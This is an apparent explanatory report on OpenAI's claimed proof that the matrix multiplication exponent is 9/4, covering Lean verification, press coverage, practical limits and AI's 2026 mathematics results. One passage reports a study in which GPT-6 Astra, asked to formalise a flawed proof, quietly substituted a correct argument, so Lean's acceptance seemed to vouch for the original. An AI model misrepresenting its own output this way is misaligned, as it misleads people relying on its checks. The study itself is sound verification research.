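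The bound has no practical use so far, because nobody knows η. It exceeds the trivial N − 1 only when w^η is at least about 7. If η were 1/10, w would have to be above 282 million, and the list would have more than 2^282,000,000 words. The sorting networks behind OpenAI's argument give an upper bound, with circuits of size roughly N(log N)². The circuit size the problem requires is therefore known only up to a power of the logarithm.

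The result is also very far from a proof that P ≠ NP. A proof by way of circuits would need a bound above every fixed power of N, while N(log N)^η is eventually smaller than even N^1.01. As an illustration, Zamir said that if he had put the chance of a proof at 1 per cent the day before, he might now put it at 5 per cent, but he stressed that this did not make a proof likely.

According to Faisal, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result, and the preprint did not indicate that it was important. The evidence that it went unnoticed is thin, because OpenAI did not respond to New Scientist and the model had evidently written down the step that leads to the new bound. Go Check Yourself locates that step, the conversion of Boolean circuits into networks, in Proposition 2.3 of the preprint. Zamir concluded that people still have to decide which questions and ideas matter.

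### Do the objections to Lean apply?

In October, Gasarch named two sources of doubt about Lean proofs. One was Peter Woit of Columbia University, a critic of string theory, whom Gasarch called a "Lean-skeptic" without describing Woit's argument. The other was a paper about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

That paper is *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026). They do not dispute that a theorem is correct once Lean has accepted its proof. They argue that Lean's check does not verify the proof written in English, because an AI that has to produce working Lean code may replace the written argument with a different one.

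In a simple example, Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

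Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version is weaker because it uses five, and its proof relies on a different infinite series. The final theorem is still proved in Lean, but the lemma as printed has not been checked by computer. They do not claim that the printed lemma is wrong.

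They also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for all programs, but people can often prove that a particular program stops. Similarly, people can check that a particular short statement about matrix multiplication means what it should, so the general theorem is no reason to doubt OpenAI's challenge file.

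The objection does apply to the 111-page text of the matrix proof. The Lean version is not a line-by-line translation of that text, since it proves the limit on networks without using the companion manuscripts. So it doesn't verify those manuscripts or every lemma in the text. It also doesn't check the short argument that leads from the value of ω to a minimum for each matrix size.

### The October withdrawals

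*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that, within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn the three algebraic geometry manuscripts with the sign error and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI had warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*), and Maier reports that the company describes the collection as "raw research data". Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. By Xena's figures, about 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so the three withdrawals are less than 1 per cent of those 400. The withdrawals are still a reason for caution about the matrix proof's companion manuscripts, though an error there would affect only the written proof and not the value of ω.

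### Does a computer check replace readers?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing them on this basis is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without first studying them and being personally convinced.

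Almost everyone who accepts that ω is 9/4, including Aaronson, relies on authority. But they can test that authority without being specialists in the subject, by reading a short file and running a program.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think that a proof should mainly provide understanding. In 1979 the two computer scientists and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. The new paper, dated six days before OpenAI published the matrix proof, applies this view to the October release, which DeMillo and Lipton call "industrial pollution". They object to automated proof on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

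The matrix theorem's statement is short and readable, so people can check that it says what was intended. The programs that check the proof could themselves contain errors, and adding more checkers can't rule this out completely, but two separately written kernels make an undetected error much less likely. The proof's usefulness is harder to defend. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers did not yet understand how the model had arrived at the bound for lists.

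DeMillo and Lipton also predict that a flood of papers will overwhelm human readers, but Zamir and Williams found the bound for Boolean circuits within ten days, in the kind of dense manuscript that DeMillo and Lipton call a dead artefact. Their discovery supports the older argument from 1979, since it came from people reading the proof and not from a computer check. But a paper that settles the value of ω was always going to attract experts, and many of the other manuscripts in OpenAI's collection may wait much longer for expert readers.

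## How did the press report the result?

The first reports appeared on 25 November 2026, within hours of OpenAI's upload. Most came from technology sites, which attributed the proof to OpenAI in their headlines without endorsing it. Reporters relied mainly on social media and OpenAI's files. Complexity theorists appeared in the coverage only in December, when the focus had shifted to Boolean circuits.

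### How the "57-year-old problem" travelled

OpenAI put the preprint in its public mathematics repository on GitHub. A user named Deedy posted about it on X, and Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, shared the post. The Swedish news site Techkoll then published *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026), a one-minute read that lists Techmeme and the preprint among its sources. It went online at 07:57 Swedish time, just before 2 a.m. in New York.

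Techkoll reported that Deedy's post described a 111-page proof about a 57-year-old problem that ranks 31st on a list of the top 500 unsolved problems in mathematics from the website ProofAtlas. Deedy also thought the problem might be second in importance only to P versus NP in algorithms research. Techkoll said this last judgement was Deedy's own and not OpenAI's.

It attaches no such warning to the ranking, where a warning is needed more. Leech and colleagues describe the ProofAtlas list as what AIs regard as the top 500, so 31st place does not reflect mathematicians' judgment. The number of unsolved problems on the list had also been dropping quickly. Leech and colleagues counted apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 in the October release alone.

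The figure of 57 years is easier to trace, because it is the time from 1969, when Strassen published the seven-multiplication method, to 2026. An outlet could have calculated it from those dates rather than taken it from Deedy. For example, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), an article on Paktechstan, has "a 57-year question" in its summary and "open since 1969" in its text, and mentions neither Deedy nor Techmeme. None of these reports discusses whether 1969 is the right year to count from.

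Techkoll's remaining source was Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where a thread linking to the preprint had 226 points and 77 comments. The thread's title was "Matrix Multiplication is Θ(n^2.25)", which is slightly more than anyone has proved. Θ means that the number of operations needed lies between two fixed multiples of n^2.25. OpenAI's lower bound is a fixed multiple of n^2.25, but the October proofs only give methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. If the best possible method took about n^2.25 · log n operations, ω would still be 9/4 and the title would be false.

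Techkoll repeated the title and said it meant that the number of operations grows roughly like n^2.25. It did not add that this applies only to the best possible methods; the school method still takes about n³ operations.

### Six reports compared

Two more reports followed within five hours of Techkoll's. The Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026) reported in *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* that OpenAI claimed to have solved a half-century-old problem. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI legt einen Beweis für eine Aufwandsgrenze beim Multiplizieren von Matrizen vor*, reported in the German web magazine Dr. Web that OpenAI had presented a proof of a limit on the effort needed to multiply matrices. The Chinese technology site DoNews published a brief, *OpenAI宣布证明矩阵乘法指数ω精确等于9/4* (2026), a day later. Maier's newsletter article, by far the most technical of the six, appeared on 30 November.

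| Report | Date | Verb in the headline | Age given to the problem | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techkoll | 25 November | "claims" | 57 years | None |
| Liberty Times | 25 November | "claims to have solved" | Half a century | No immediate speed-up for AI; Lean proof narrower than the paper; no outside review |
| Seyfferth | 25 November | "presents a proof" | None in the headline or summary | Summary promises to explain "what remains open" |
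| Faisal | 25 November | "claims it has proved" | 57 years | No peer review; Lean proof excludes division; no practical speed-up |
| DoNews | 26 November | "announces" | None | Applies to very large matrices; real speed depends on constant factors and hardware |
| Maier | 30 November | "claims" | More than fifty years | Lean proof only partial |

The verbs don't reliably show how firmly each outlet endorsed the result. The Liberty Times headline begins with "claims" but then says without qualification that the exponent is settled at 2.25. The article itself includes the condition "if this proof holds". Seyfferth's headline is neutral, but the summary beneath it states as fact that matrix multiplication cannot go faster than the exponent 9/4.

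Techkoll, the Liberty Times, Faisal and DoNews quoted no specialist. The first three writers could not have used Aaronson's post, which went online more than seven hours after the German article. Faisal wrote that no mathematician outside OpenAI had yet commented, which stopped being true when Aaronson's post appeared later that day. DoNews had most of a day to find the post but did not mention it.

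AI wrote at least two of the six reports. Techkoll labels its article as written by AI and reviewed by a named editor, Anders Stensiö, and DoNews ends with a notice that an AI model generated the text. DoNews gives the most exact statement of the theorem in any of the short reports: for every exponent above 9/4 some algorithm is that fast, and for every exponent below 9/4 none is. It also explains that OpenAI proved one half of the result in October and the other in November, but it leaves out who checked the proof and how. Techkoll attributes claims carefully but omits the October result, so its readers would not learn that half of the answer had been proved seven weeks earlier.

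### The fullest news story and its mistakes

Faisal's article includes more of the mathematics than the other news reports. Faisal explains that the preprint gives a minimum number of multiplications for matrices of every size. For example, multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes at least about 5.9 million multiplications with an algorithm of Strassen's kind. The school method takes 1.07 billion, and the answer has about 1 million entries.

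Faisal also reported a consequence for matrices that are not square. Multiplying an n-by-m matrix by an m-by-n matrix gives n² entries however small m is, so the exponent cannot fall below 2. The exponent is exactly 2 if m is a small enough power of n, and the "dual exponent" is the largest such power. According to Faisal, the preprint places it between 1/2 and 2/3. When n is a million, these powers correspond to m = 1,000 and m = 10,000. The lower bound of 1/2 matches what Amanov and colleagues had shown in October for multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix.

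According to the article, the result disproves both the belief that ω = 2 and a prediction that Strassen made in 1994 about "tight" tensors, a class that includes matrix multiplication. The prediction would have implied an exponent of 2.

However, one phrase in Faisal's explanation of the proof, if taken literally, makes the argument seem to fail. Faisal writes that an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could compress certain tensor networks "far more than is already known to be possible". That would be a new record, but not a contradiction. The proof works because OpenAI had shown that so much compression is impossible.

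Faisal also gets some of the history wrong, writing that Pass published an "independent" proof of the upper bound in October and that others then extended the bound to every field. In fact, Pass reworked OpenAI's argument, and Lü had already extended the bound three weeks before the version of Pass's paper dated 30 October.

### Were the outlets right to write "claims"?

Reporters had good reason to do so on 25 November. OpenAI had published a Lean proof, but no outsider rebuilt it until Go Check Yourself did on 5 December. A reporter with an hour could not have run a quarter of a million lines of code or judged whether the formal statement matched the claimed result.

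The articles gave weaker reasons than this one. According to Faisal's standfirst, OpenAI itself warns that some of its AI-generated mathematics could have issues. The warning, which Faisal later quotes in full, concerns "unformalized results", but OpenAI had formalised ω = 9/4 in Lean. Faisal also writes that the company had withdrawn three papers from the same collection "a day later". Without a date, this reads as though OpenAI had begun withdrawing papers the day after the matrix result. OpenAI withdrew the three papers in October, and they were algebraic geometry papers without Lean proofs.

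Both Faisal and the Liberty Times correctly point out that the Lean proof covers less than the written paper, which was a good catch for same-day reporting. Faisal identifies the difference as division and calls it a step that no machine has checked. Neither article explains that this difference doesn't put the value of ω in doubt, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove division without changing the exponent. Readers would have needed a specialist to tell them this, and neither article included one.

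National newspapers had used much bolder language in October. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its collection of results, the Hindustan Times (2026) ran an article under the headline *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. According to the rest of the headline, AI had "just cracked hundreds more". The headline does not include the word "claims" or mention who had checked the work. The article seems to have come from The Wall Street Journal, which is named in the illustration credit.

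The evidence at that point was thinner than it was for ω in November. Leech and colleagues reported three days later that 42 per cent of the October problems came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, so "hundreds" was a fair summary of the claim. But the headline presented the claim as established fact. The press was more careful about a single theorem with a Lean proof than it had been about a large batch of mostly unchecked results. The two sets of articles come from different kinds of outlet, so this doesn't show that any one newsroom had grown more cautious.

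### A paper without a press release

OpenAI introduced the October release in a post dated 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company described how it had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also set out procedures for revising and citing the papers, and committed to better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. The Hindustan Times presented all this as an attempt to "win back the world of math".

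OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar for the matrix proof. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't even bother to issue press releases anymore" and just upload papers. On the evening of 24 November, he and his dinner guests followed the two companies' repositories on their phones and a laptop to see what would come next. OpenAI seems only to have uploaded a file, so DoNews' verb "announces" is too strong.

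Reporters had no spokesperson to quote and no summary for lay readers, and the paper named no author except "OpenAI". For context, the Liberty Times and Faisal both used the general notes in the GitHub repository. According to those notes, an unnamed internal model produced the papers, and readers should treat them as raw research data. The two articles, written in different languages, contain nearly the same cautions because they share this source, so their agreement is not evidence that two newsrooms investigated separately.

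Because there was no announcement, social media also had more influence over which paper became news. OpenAI uploaded its exact result on the Fourier transform the same evening, and Aaronson wrote a paragraph about it in the same post, but Techkoll, the Liberty Times, Faisal and DoNews left it out. The matrix paper had a round number in its title and a post on X that supplied an age and a rank, while the Fourier paper's title, *The logarithmic exponent of finite Fourier transforms*, contains much less that a reporter could use.

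### The competition for attention

The matrix proof came four days after Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one day after the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and two days before Thanksgiving in the United States. Aaronson remarked that the Riemann proof "already feels like last week's news", but general readers were still reading about it. On the morning of 25 November, an article about the Riemann proof led Techkoll's most-read list, and one about VP ≠ VNP came second.

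On the Liberty Times site, the VP ≠ VNP story was the fourth most popular article, behind stories about Anthropic's falling share price and a slump on the Taiwanese stock market, and an interview about drug development. The story's headline called VP versus VNP a 47-year-old problem. Deedy's label for the matrix exponent also gave the problem's age, which is a common way to convey that a problem is hard without explaining what it is.

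These rankings show which stories the matrix article was competing with, but they cannot show that readers cared less about ω. Techkoll last updated its page three minutes after publishing the article, too soon for it to have climbed the list.

The Riemann story also had a named mathematician, Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude on the proof, and a million-dollar prize. The matrix story had neither. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a running list of AI news about mathematics, was still carrying new stories about whether the Clay Institute, which offers the prize, would pay it, and to whom. Reluctance to state a computer-checked result as fact appeared in the Riemann coverage too. One of those headlines still said "if" Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis, although an older one beneath it reported that the Lean proof had been checked in under 48 hours.

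The other story competing with the proof for coverage was about cryptography, and part of it came from the same post in which Aaronson celebrated the proof. Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the AI companies were holding back one or more major results about breaking codes. He was much less sure what the results were, and worried that accounts of them had become garbled as people passed them on. He mentioned ECDSA, the signature scheme that protects Bitcoin wallets, only when telling readers who wanted rumours about it to look elsewhere, and he did not report that anyone had broken it.

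Aaronson said he did not want cryptography to overshadow the mathematics. But by early December, two of the three leading stories on AIAIAI.FYI's mathematics page were about cryptography, and none was about the matrix exponent. One, which the site tagged "Rumor", reported that technology companies were speeding up encryption upgrades after warnings from the US National Security Agency about an unpublished AI discovery. The other was about Anthropic's work on encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

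The November theorem itself does not threaten encryption. It proves that faster methods for multiplying matrices do not exist, so it gives attackers nothing to use.

One post covered the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the Fourier transform, VP ≠ VNP and the rumours about codes, so the number of people who read or shared it doesn't measure interest in ω. The same is true of any page that combines the week's mathematical news into one item.

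### The second round of coverage

The preprint returned to the news on 4 and 5 December, this time with comments from experts, when New Scientist and then Faisal covered Zamir and Williams's discovery about Boolean circuits. Faisal's headline said that OpenAI's AI had "quietly solved" a problem from the 1970s and that nobody at the company had noticed. The page's summary also claims that the model hid the result inside the paper. Nothing suggests that it did, since the proof about matrices needs this bound.

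Faisal's verbs had also become inconsistent. In the 5 December article, he wrote that the model "solved" the circuit problem, but still wrote that the paper "claims" ω is 9/4. Both results rest on the same limit for tensor networks, so anyone who doubts that limit has to doubt both. ω = 9/4 was also the only one of the two that OpenAI had proved in Lean from start to finish.

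## Is it a 57-year-old problem, and will computers get faster?

Specialists and the press both date the search for the best exponent from Strassen's 1969 paper, although Strassen did not pose the problem there. Computers will not get faster, because the known methods with exponents near 9/4 save work only on matrices far too large to store. The theorem matters more for other algorithms whose running times depend on ω, because those running times now have definite values.

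### What Strassen's paper asked

Gaussian elimination solves a system of n linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate the unknowns one by one. This takes on the order of n³ steps. In 1965 Klyuev and Kokovkin-Shcherbak showed that no method that operates only on whole rows and columns does better.

Strassen's *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal* (1969) showed that one can do better without this restriction. The three-page paper gives a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in fewer than 4.7 · n^(log₂7) operations, then uses it to invert matrices, solve systems of equations and compute determinants with the same exponent. It does not pose an open problem, define a best exponent or guess what that exponent might be. The journal received the paper on 12 December 1968, so the method was almost 58 years old when OpenAI published the lower bound.

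Harry Lewis, introducing a 2021 reprint of Strassen's paper, wrote that it led to the "still unsolved problem of how much smaller the exponent can be". But researchers may have taken some years to treat the exponent as a quantity in its own right. Bunch and Hopcroft (1974), in *Triangular factorization and inversion by fast matrix multiplication*, extended fast inversion to every invertible matrix and still gave the number of operations as a multiple of n^(log₂7). Researchers were certainly asking the modern question by 1981, when Coppersmith and Winograd proved that any single recipe of Strassen's kind can be improved, so that none attains the best possible exponent. The problem in its exact form is therefore at least 45 years old, and probably a little older.

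It is harder to say when ω = 2 became the common guess. Cohn and colleagues wrote in 2005 that it was widely believed, but the belief could be older. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as the researchers' goal and calls opinions about it "a sense of how the world should be".

### What the label hides

Specialists normally count from 1969, so the date implied by Faisal's "57-year question" is sound. In the paper that set the 2020 record, Alman and Vassilevska Williams credit Strassen with the first non-trivial upper bound on ω in 1969, and *Finite matrix multiplication algorithms from infinite groups* also starts its history in that year.

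The label "57-year-old problem" is misleading about what happened in November. OpenAI had already supplied half of the answer in October, and only the other half, the lower bound on the exponent, had seen no progress since 1969. Readers will also tend to assume that researchers in the field got what they were looking for, but many were looking for a method with exponent 2, which the theorem shows doesn't exist.

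### How much is a smaller exponent worth?

If each method took exactly n raised to its exponent operations, with no constant factor, a machine that does a trillion operations a second would multiply matrices with 10,000 rows in the following times.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 1 trillion | 1 second |
| 2.807 | Strassen | 170 billion | 0.17 seconds |
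| 2.371 | August 2026 record | 3 billion | 3 milliseconds |
| 2.25 | Proved limit | 1 billion | 1 millisecond |
| 2 | The old hope | 100 million | 0.1 milliseconds |

The limit is 1,000 times smaller than the school method's operation count, but only about three times smaller than the August record. In theory, most of the gain was already available before OpenAI's work, but nobody was using it.

The reason is the constant factor, C, which the exponent does not include. A method that takes C · n^2.25 operations beats n³ only for matrices with more than C^(4/3) rows. If C is 1,000, the break-even point is 10,000 rows and the advantage in the table disappears. If C is a million, the break-even point is 100 million rows, and a single matrix that size would fill 80 petabytes at eight bytes per entry.

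Strassen's method shows how much the constant matters. If it is applied all the way down to single numbers, the constant is 7 and the method uses fewer operations than the school method only for matrices with more than 512 rows. In his 1969 paper, Strassen stops splitting when the blocks have between 17 and 32 rows and multiplies those by the school method. That lowers the constant to 4.7, which guarantees fewer operations for matrices with about 90 rows or more.

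### At what size would a 9/4 method pay off?

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic", which Pass applies to the explicit 9/4 method. Pass gives no break-even size, but the construction implies a minimum. Each round of the method loses a factor of 64 and lengthens the polynomials, and the method makes up for this by packing products together in many variables at once. It needs at least 74 variables to beat even the school method, and that minimum occurs at c = 4, where c is the number of multiplications in Pass's basic trick. One step then handles about 10⁵⁶ products together, and the matrices must have more rows than the square of that number, or about 10¹¹², compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

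Pass wanted a simple proof and did not try to keep the matrices small, so a more careful construction could probably make them much smaller. In October, Amanov and colleagues counted about (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications for matrices with a⁸ rows, which gives a very optimistic estimate of the break-even point. If we treat that count as exact and ignore the method's other work, it first falls below Strassen's n^2.807 at a = 15, or 2.6 billion rows. One such matrix has more than six billion billion entries. The true break-even point must be higher because the ignored work is considerable.

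The earlier record-setting methods were no more practical. Renfei Zhou, who worked on several of them, said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that "we never run the method" on a computer and only analyse it.

### What software and chips use

Most scientific software multiplies matrices with a library that follows the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) standard. A contributor to *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a discussion on the forum of the programming language Julia, says that people with very large matrices sometimes apply one or two rounds of Strassen's method, then multiply the remaining blocks with an ordinary BLAS routine. The contributor doesn't think any common BLAS library has adopted the method, because it needs extra storage, helps less with tall or wide matrices and gives weaker guarantees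 of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is easy to reproduce. With a = f = 1, b = 0 and h = 10²⁰, the top-right entry of a 2-by-2 product, af + bh, is 1. Strassen's method computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h. A computer that keeps 16 digits rounds f − h to −10²⁰, so the two terms cancel and the answer is 0, while the school method gets 1. Such extreme numbers are unusual, but smaller errors of the same kind can build up over many rounds.

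AI chips are even better suited to the school method. They contain large arrays of units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, as the school method does. Strassen's method would save some of those steps, but it would need separate additions and more traffic to and from memory, which is often the slower part. Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*, writes that the fast methods still struggle to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

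If fast multiplication spreads, it will more likely be through small recipes with small constants. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers, where two rounds of Strassen's method take 49. Its exponent of 2.792 is well above 9/4, but the blocks are small enough to use. The November theorem doesn't rule out such work, because at practical sizes the minimum it sets is far below the school method's count.

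### Inverting a matrix

Theorists often write an algorithm's running time as n^ω when its main step is a matrix multiplication. Until this autumn, that was only known to lie between n² and n^2.372. Maier notes that such running times now have a definite value, although other methods may solve the same problems faster.

For inverting a matrix, there is no better route. Strassen cut the matrix into four blocks and inverted it with two inversions and six multiplications of half the size, so inversion has an exponent no larger than that of multiplication. It cannot have a smaller one either. Given two matrices A and B, build a matrix three times as large from nine blocks, where I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere):

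- top row: I, A, 0
- middle row: 0, I, B
- bottom row: 0, 0, I

The block matrix with rows (I, A, 0), (0, I, B) and (0, 0, I) has an inverse whose top row is (I, −A, AB). Inverting it therefore gives the product AB, so a faster way to invert matrices would also be a faster way to multiply them. The exponent of inversion is exactly 9/4, and a less obvious argument gives the same exponent for determinants. "Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal", Strassen's 1969 paper, left open which exponent is optimal. The theorem shows that it is 9/4 for these two tasks, compared with 3 for Gaussian elimination.

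### Finding triangles

Other problems have only a one-way link to ω. One is determining whether a network of points, some of them joined by lines, contains three points that are all joined to one another. With 10,000 points, there are 167 billion groups of three to check.

Matrix multiplication can be used to find triangles faster. A matrix represents the network, with a 1 in row i and column j if points i and j are joined, and a 0 otherwise. In the square of this matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the number of points joined to both i and j. If that entry is positive and i and j are also joined, the network contains a triangle.

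Suppose four points are joined by the lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Points 1 and 2 are joined and share one neighbour, point 3, so the three points form a triangle. Points 1 and 4 also share point 3, but no line joins them, so they don't form a triangle with it. The entries for the joined pairs add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, which counts the one triangle once for each side.

After the multiplication, only n² entries remain to be checked, so the method takes about n^ω steps, which is now known to be about n^2.25. If ω had been 2, the method could have found a triangle in little more time than it takes to read the matrix, but the proof rules that out.

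A different algorithm might still find triangles faster than matrix multiplication can, because it only has to answer yes or no instead of computing all n² numbers in the matrix product. The lower bound is also limited to arithmetic circuits, and a triangle algorithm can work with bits. In the worst case it must look at on the order of n² pairs of points, so the best exponent is between 2 and 9/4.

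For networks with few lines, a faster algorithm has existed since the 1990s. Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick separated the points with at most D neighbours from the busier ones. If the network has m lines, one can find every triangle that includes a quiet point in about mD steps, by taking each line from such a point and trying the point's other neighbours. At most 2m/D points are busy, because the numbers of neighbours add up to 2m, and matrix multiplication finds the triangles among those in about (m/D)^ω steps. Choosing D to balance the two costs gives a total of about

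m^(2ω/(ω + 1)).

With ω = 9/4, the exponent is 18/13, or about 1.385, compared with 1.407 under the August record and 1.333 if ω had been 2. For a network with a million points and a million lines, m^(18/13) is about 200 million steps, while squaring the full matrix would take n^2.25, or about 32 trillion, again with all constants set to 1.

### A warning from shortest paths

An unbeaten running time is weak evidence that no faster algorithm exists, as another network problem shows. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points when each line has a length. A standard algorithm takes about n³ steps, and researchers widely believed that no fixed power below 3 was possible. Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic found an n^2.9995 algorithm for whole-number lengths in October. Ignoring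 constant factors, it would save less than half a per cent of the steps on 10,000 points. Yet it disproved that belief, along with the same belief about some 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

The value of ω does not settle this problem in either direction. The length of the shortest route from i to j through some point k is the minimum, over all k, of the distance from i to k plus the distance from k to j. This has the form of a matrix product, with "plus" in place of multiplication and "minimum" in place of addition. But Strassen's method relies on subtracting terms it has added, and a minimum can't be undone. If the smaller of two distances is 3, the other could be any distance from 3 up.

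The lower bound for ω = 9/4 is proved, so no faster algorithm within arithmetic circuits can beat it, as one did the old conjectured limit for shortest paths. Gasarch proposes a new conjectured limit of about n^2.5 for shortest paths. The post also proposes one of n^1.5 for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, "at least until AI" beats that too.

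## Is it a milestone for AI-driven mathematics?

The proof that ω cannot be below 9/4 is a milestone for complexity theory. Its importance to AI's record in mathematics is harder to judge, because AI had already solved several famous problems in 2026 and OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing about how its model found the proof.

The case for calling the proof a milestone is that there was little earlier work to build on. An online list of open problems has an entry on *Matrix Multiplication*, last verified by its maintainer on 10 August 2026. The entry gives ω = 2 as the "running conjecture" and records no lower bound that grows faster than n². Under "endgame", meaning a way to finish the problem, it lists "none known". Fifteen weeks later, an AI model had proved a lower bound that specialists did not know how to reach, and the exponent was not the one they expected. Aaronson had thought any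 bound above 2 might be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP.

### A year of solved problems

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI (2026) announced on the 20th.
- In September, OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.
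- On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture and the upper bound of 9/4 on ω.
- In late October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude.
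- On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

Faisal reports that in the first week of December, OpenAI posted a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a well-known problem in topology. The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 followed a day later.

### How the exponent result differs

The unit distance proof and the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis also contradicted what many specialists believed, but each did so with a construction. In May the model found arrangements of points with more unit distances than Erdős had thought possible. In October OpenAI's AI found an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be chosen to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the time needed for n variables grows at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.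 The exponent in the new algorithm's running time is a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every such c.

Refuting ω = 2 required a proof that no algorithm is fast enough, so it could not be done by finding an algorithm. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis also showed that something cannot exist, but they confirmed what most mathematicians believed. Of the individual problems in the list, the matrix exponent is the only one where AI overturned the favoured answer with such a proof.

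OpenAI's two proofs also determine ω exactly, whereas the exponent for unit distances could still be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3. Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that the new arrangements have at least n^1.014 unit-distance pairs for infinitely many n, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is a multiple of n^(4/3).

The exponent proof was not a first. On 2 August, the complexity theorist Henry Yuen counted new circuit lower bounds among OpenAI's latest results (Yuen 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). The proof of VP ≠ VNP, another lower bound theorists had sought for decades, came a day before the exponent proof. OpenAI had used the word "milestone" in May for the unit distance proof, when it said that AI had for the first time solved a prominent problem central to a field on its own. The mathematician Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, also called that proof "a milestone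 in AI mathematics". The exponent proof came six months later, so it is not a milestone if a milestone has to be the first of its kind.

Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the same companion paper as Gowers, proposed a better test, which is to ask of an AI-generated proof, "has this taught us something new about the problem?" For unit distances the answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected. The answer for the exponent proof should be at least as favorable, because it connects matrix multiplication to the problem of finding duplicates in a list, and within ten days Or Zamir and Ryan Williams had used it to derive a new bound for Boolean circuits.

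### How was the proof produced?

The preprint names no author except "OpenAI". Faisal attributes it to an unnamed internal model that the company has not released.

OpenAI said that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). In its post of 6 October, the company added that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and $100 to $1,000 per result. They point out that at that price OpenAI cannot have used a swarm of 10,000 agents like the one it used for Navier–Stokes, which executives said cost "millions of dollars".

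These figures cover only the successes. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and reported results on 372, or 9 per cent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost closer to $1,000 to $11,000, which is still very little for a theorem that specialists had sought for years.

Both statements date from early October and concern the results released then, so none of this can be applied to the November proof. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prompt, a computing cost or a number of attempts for the lower bound, and it has not said whether the same model found it.

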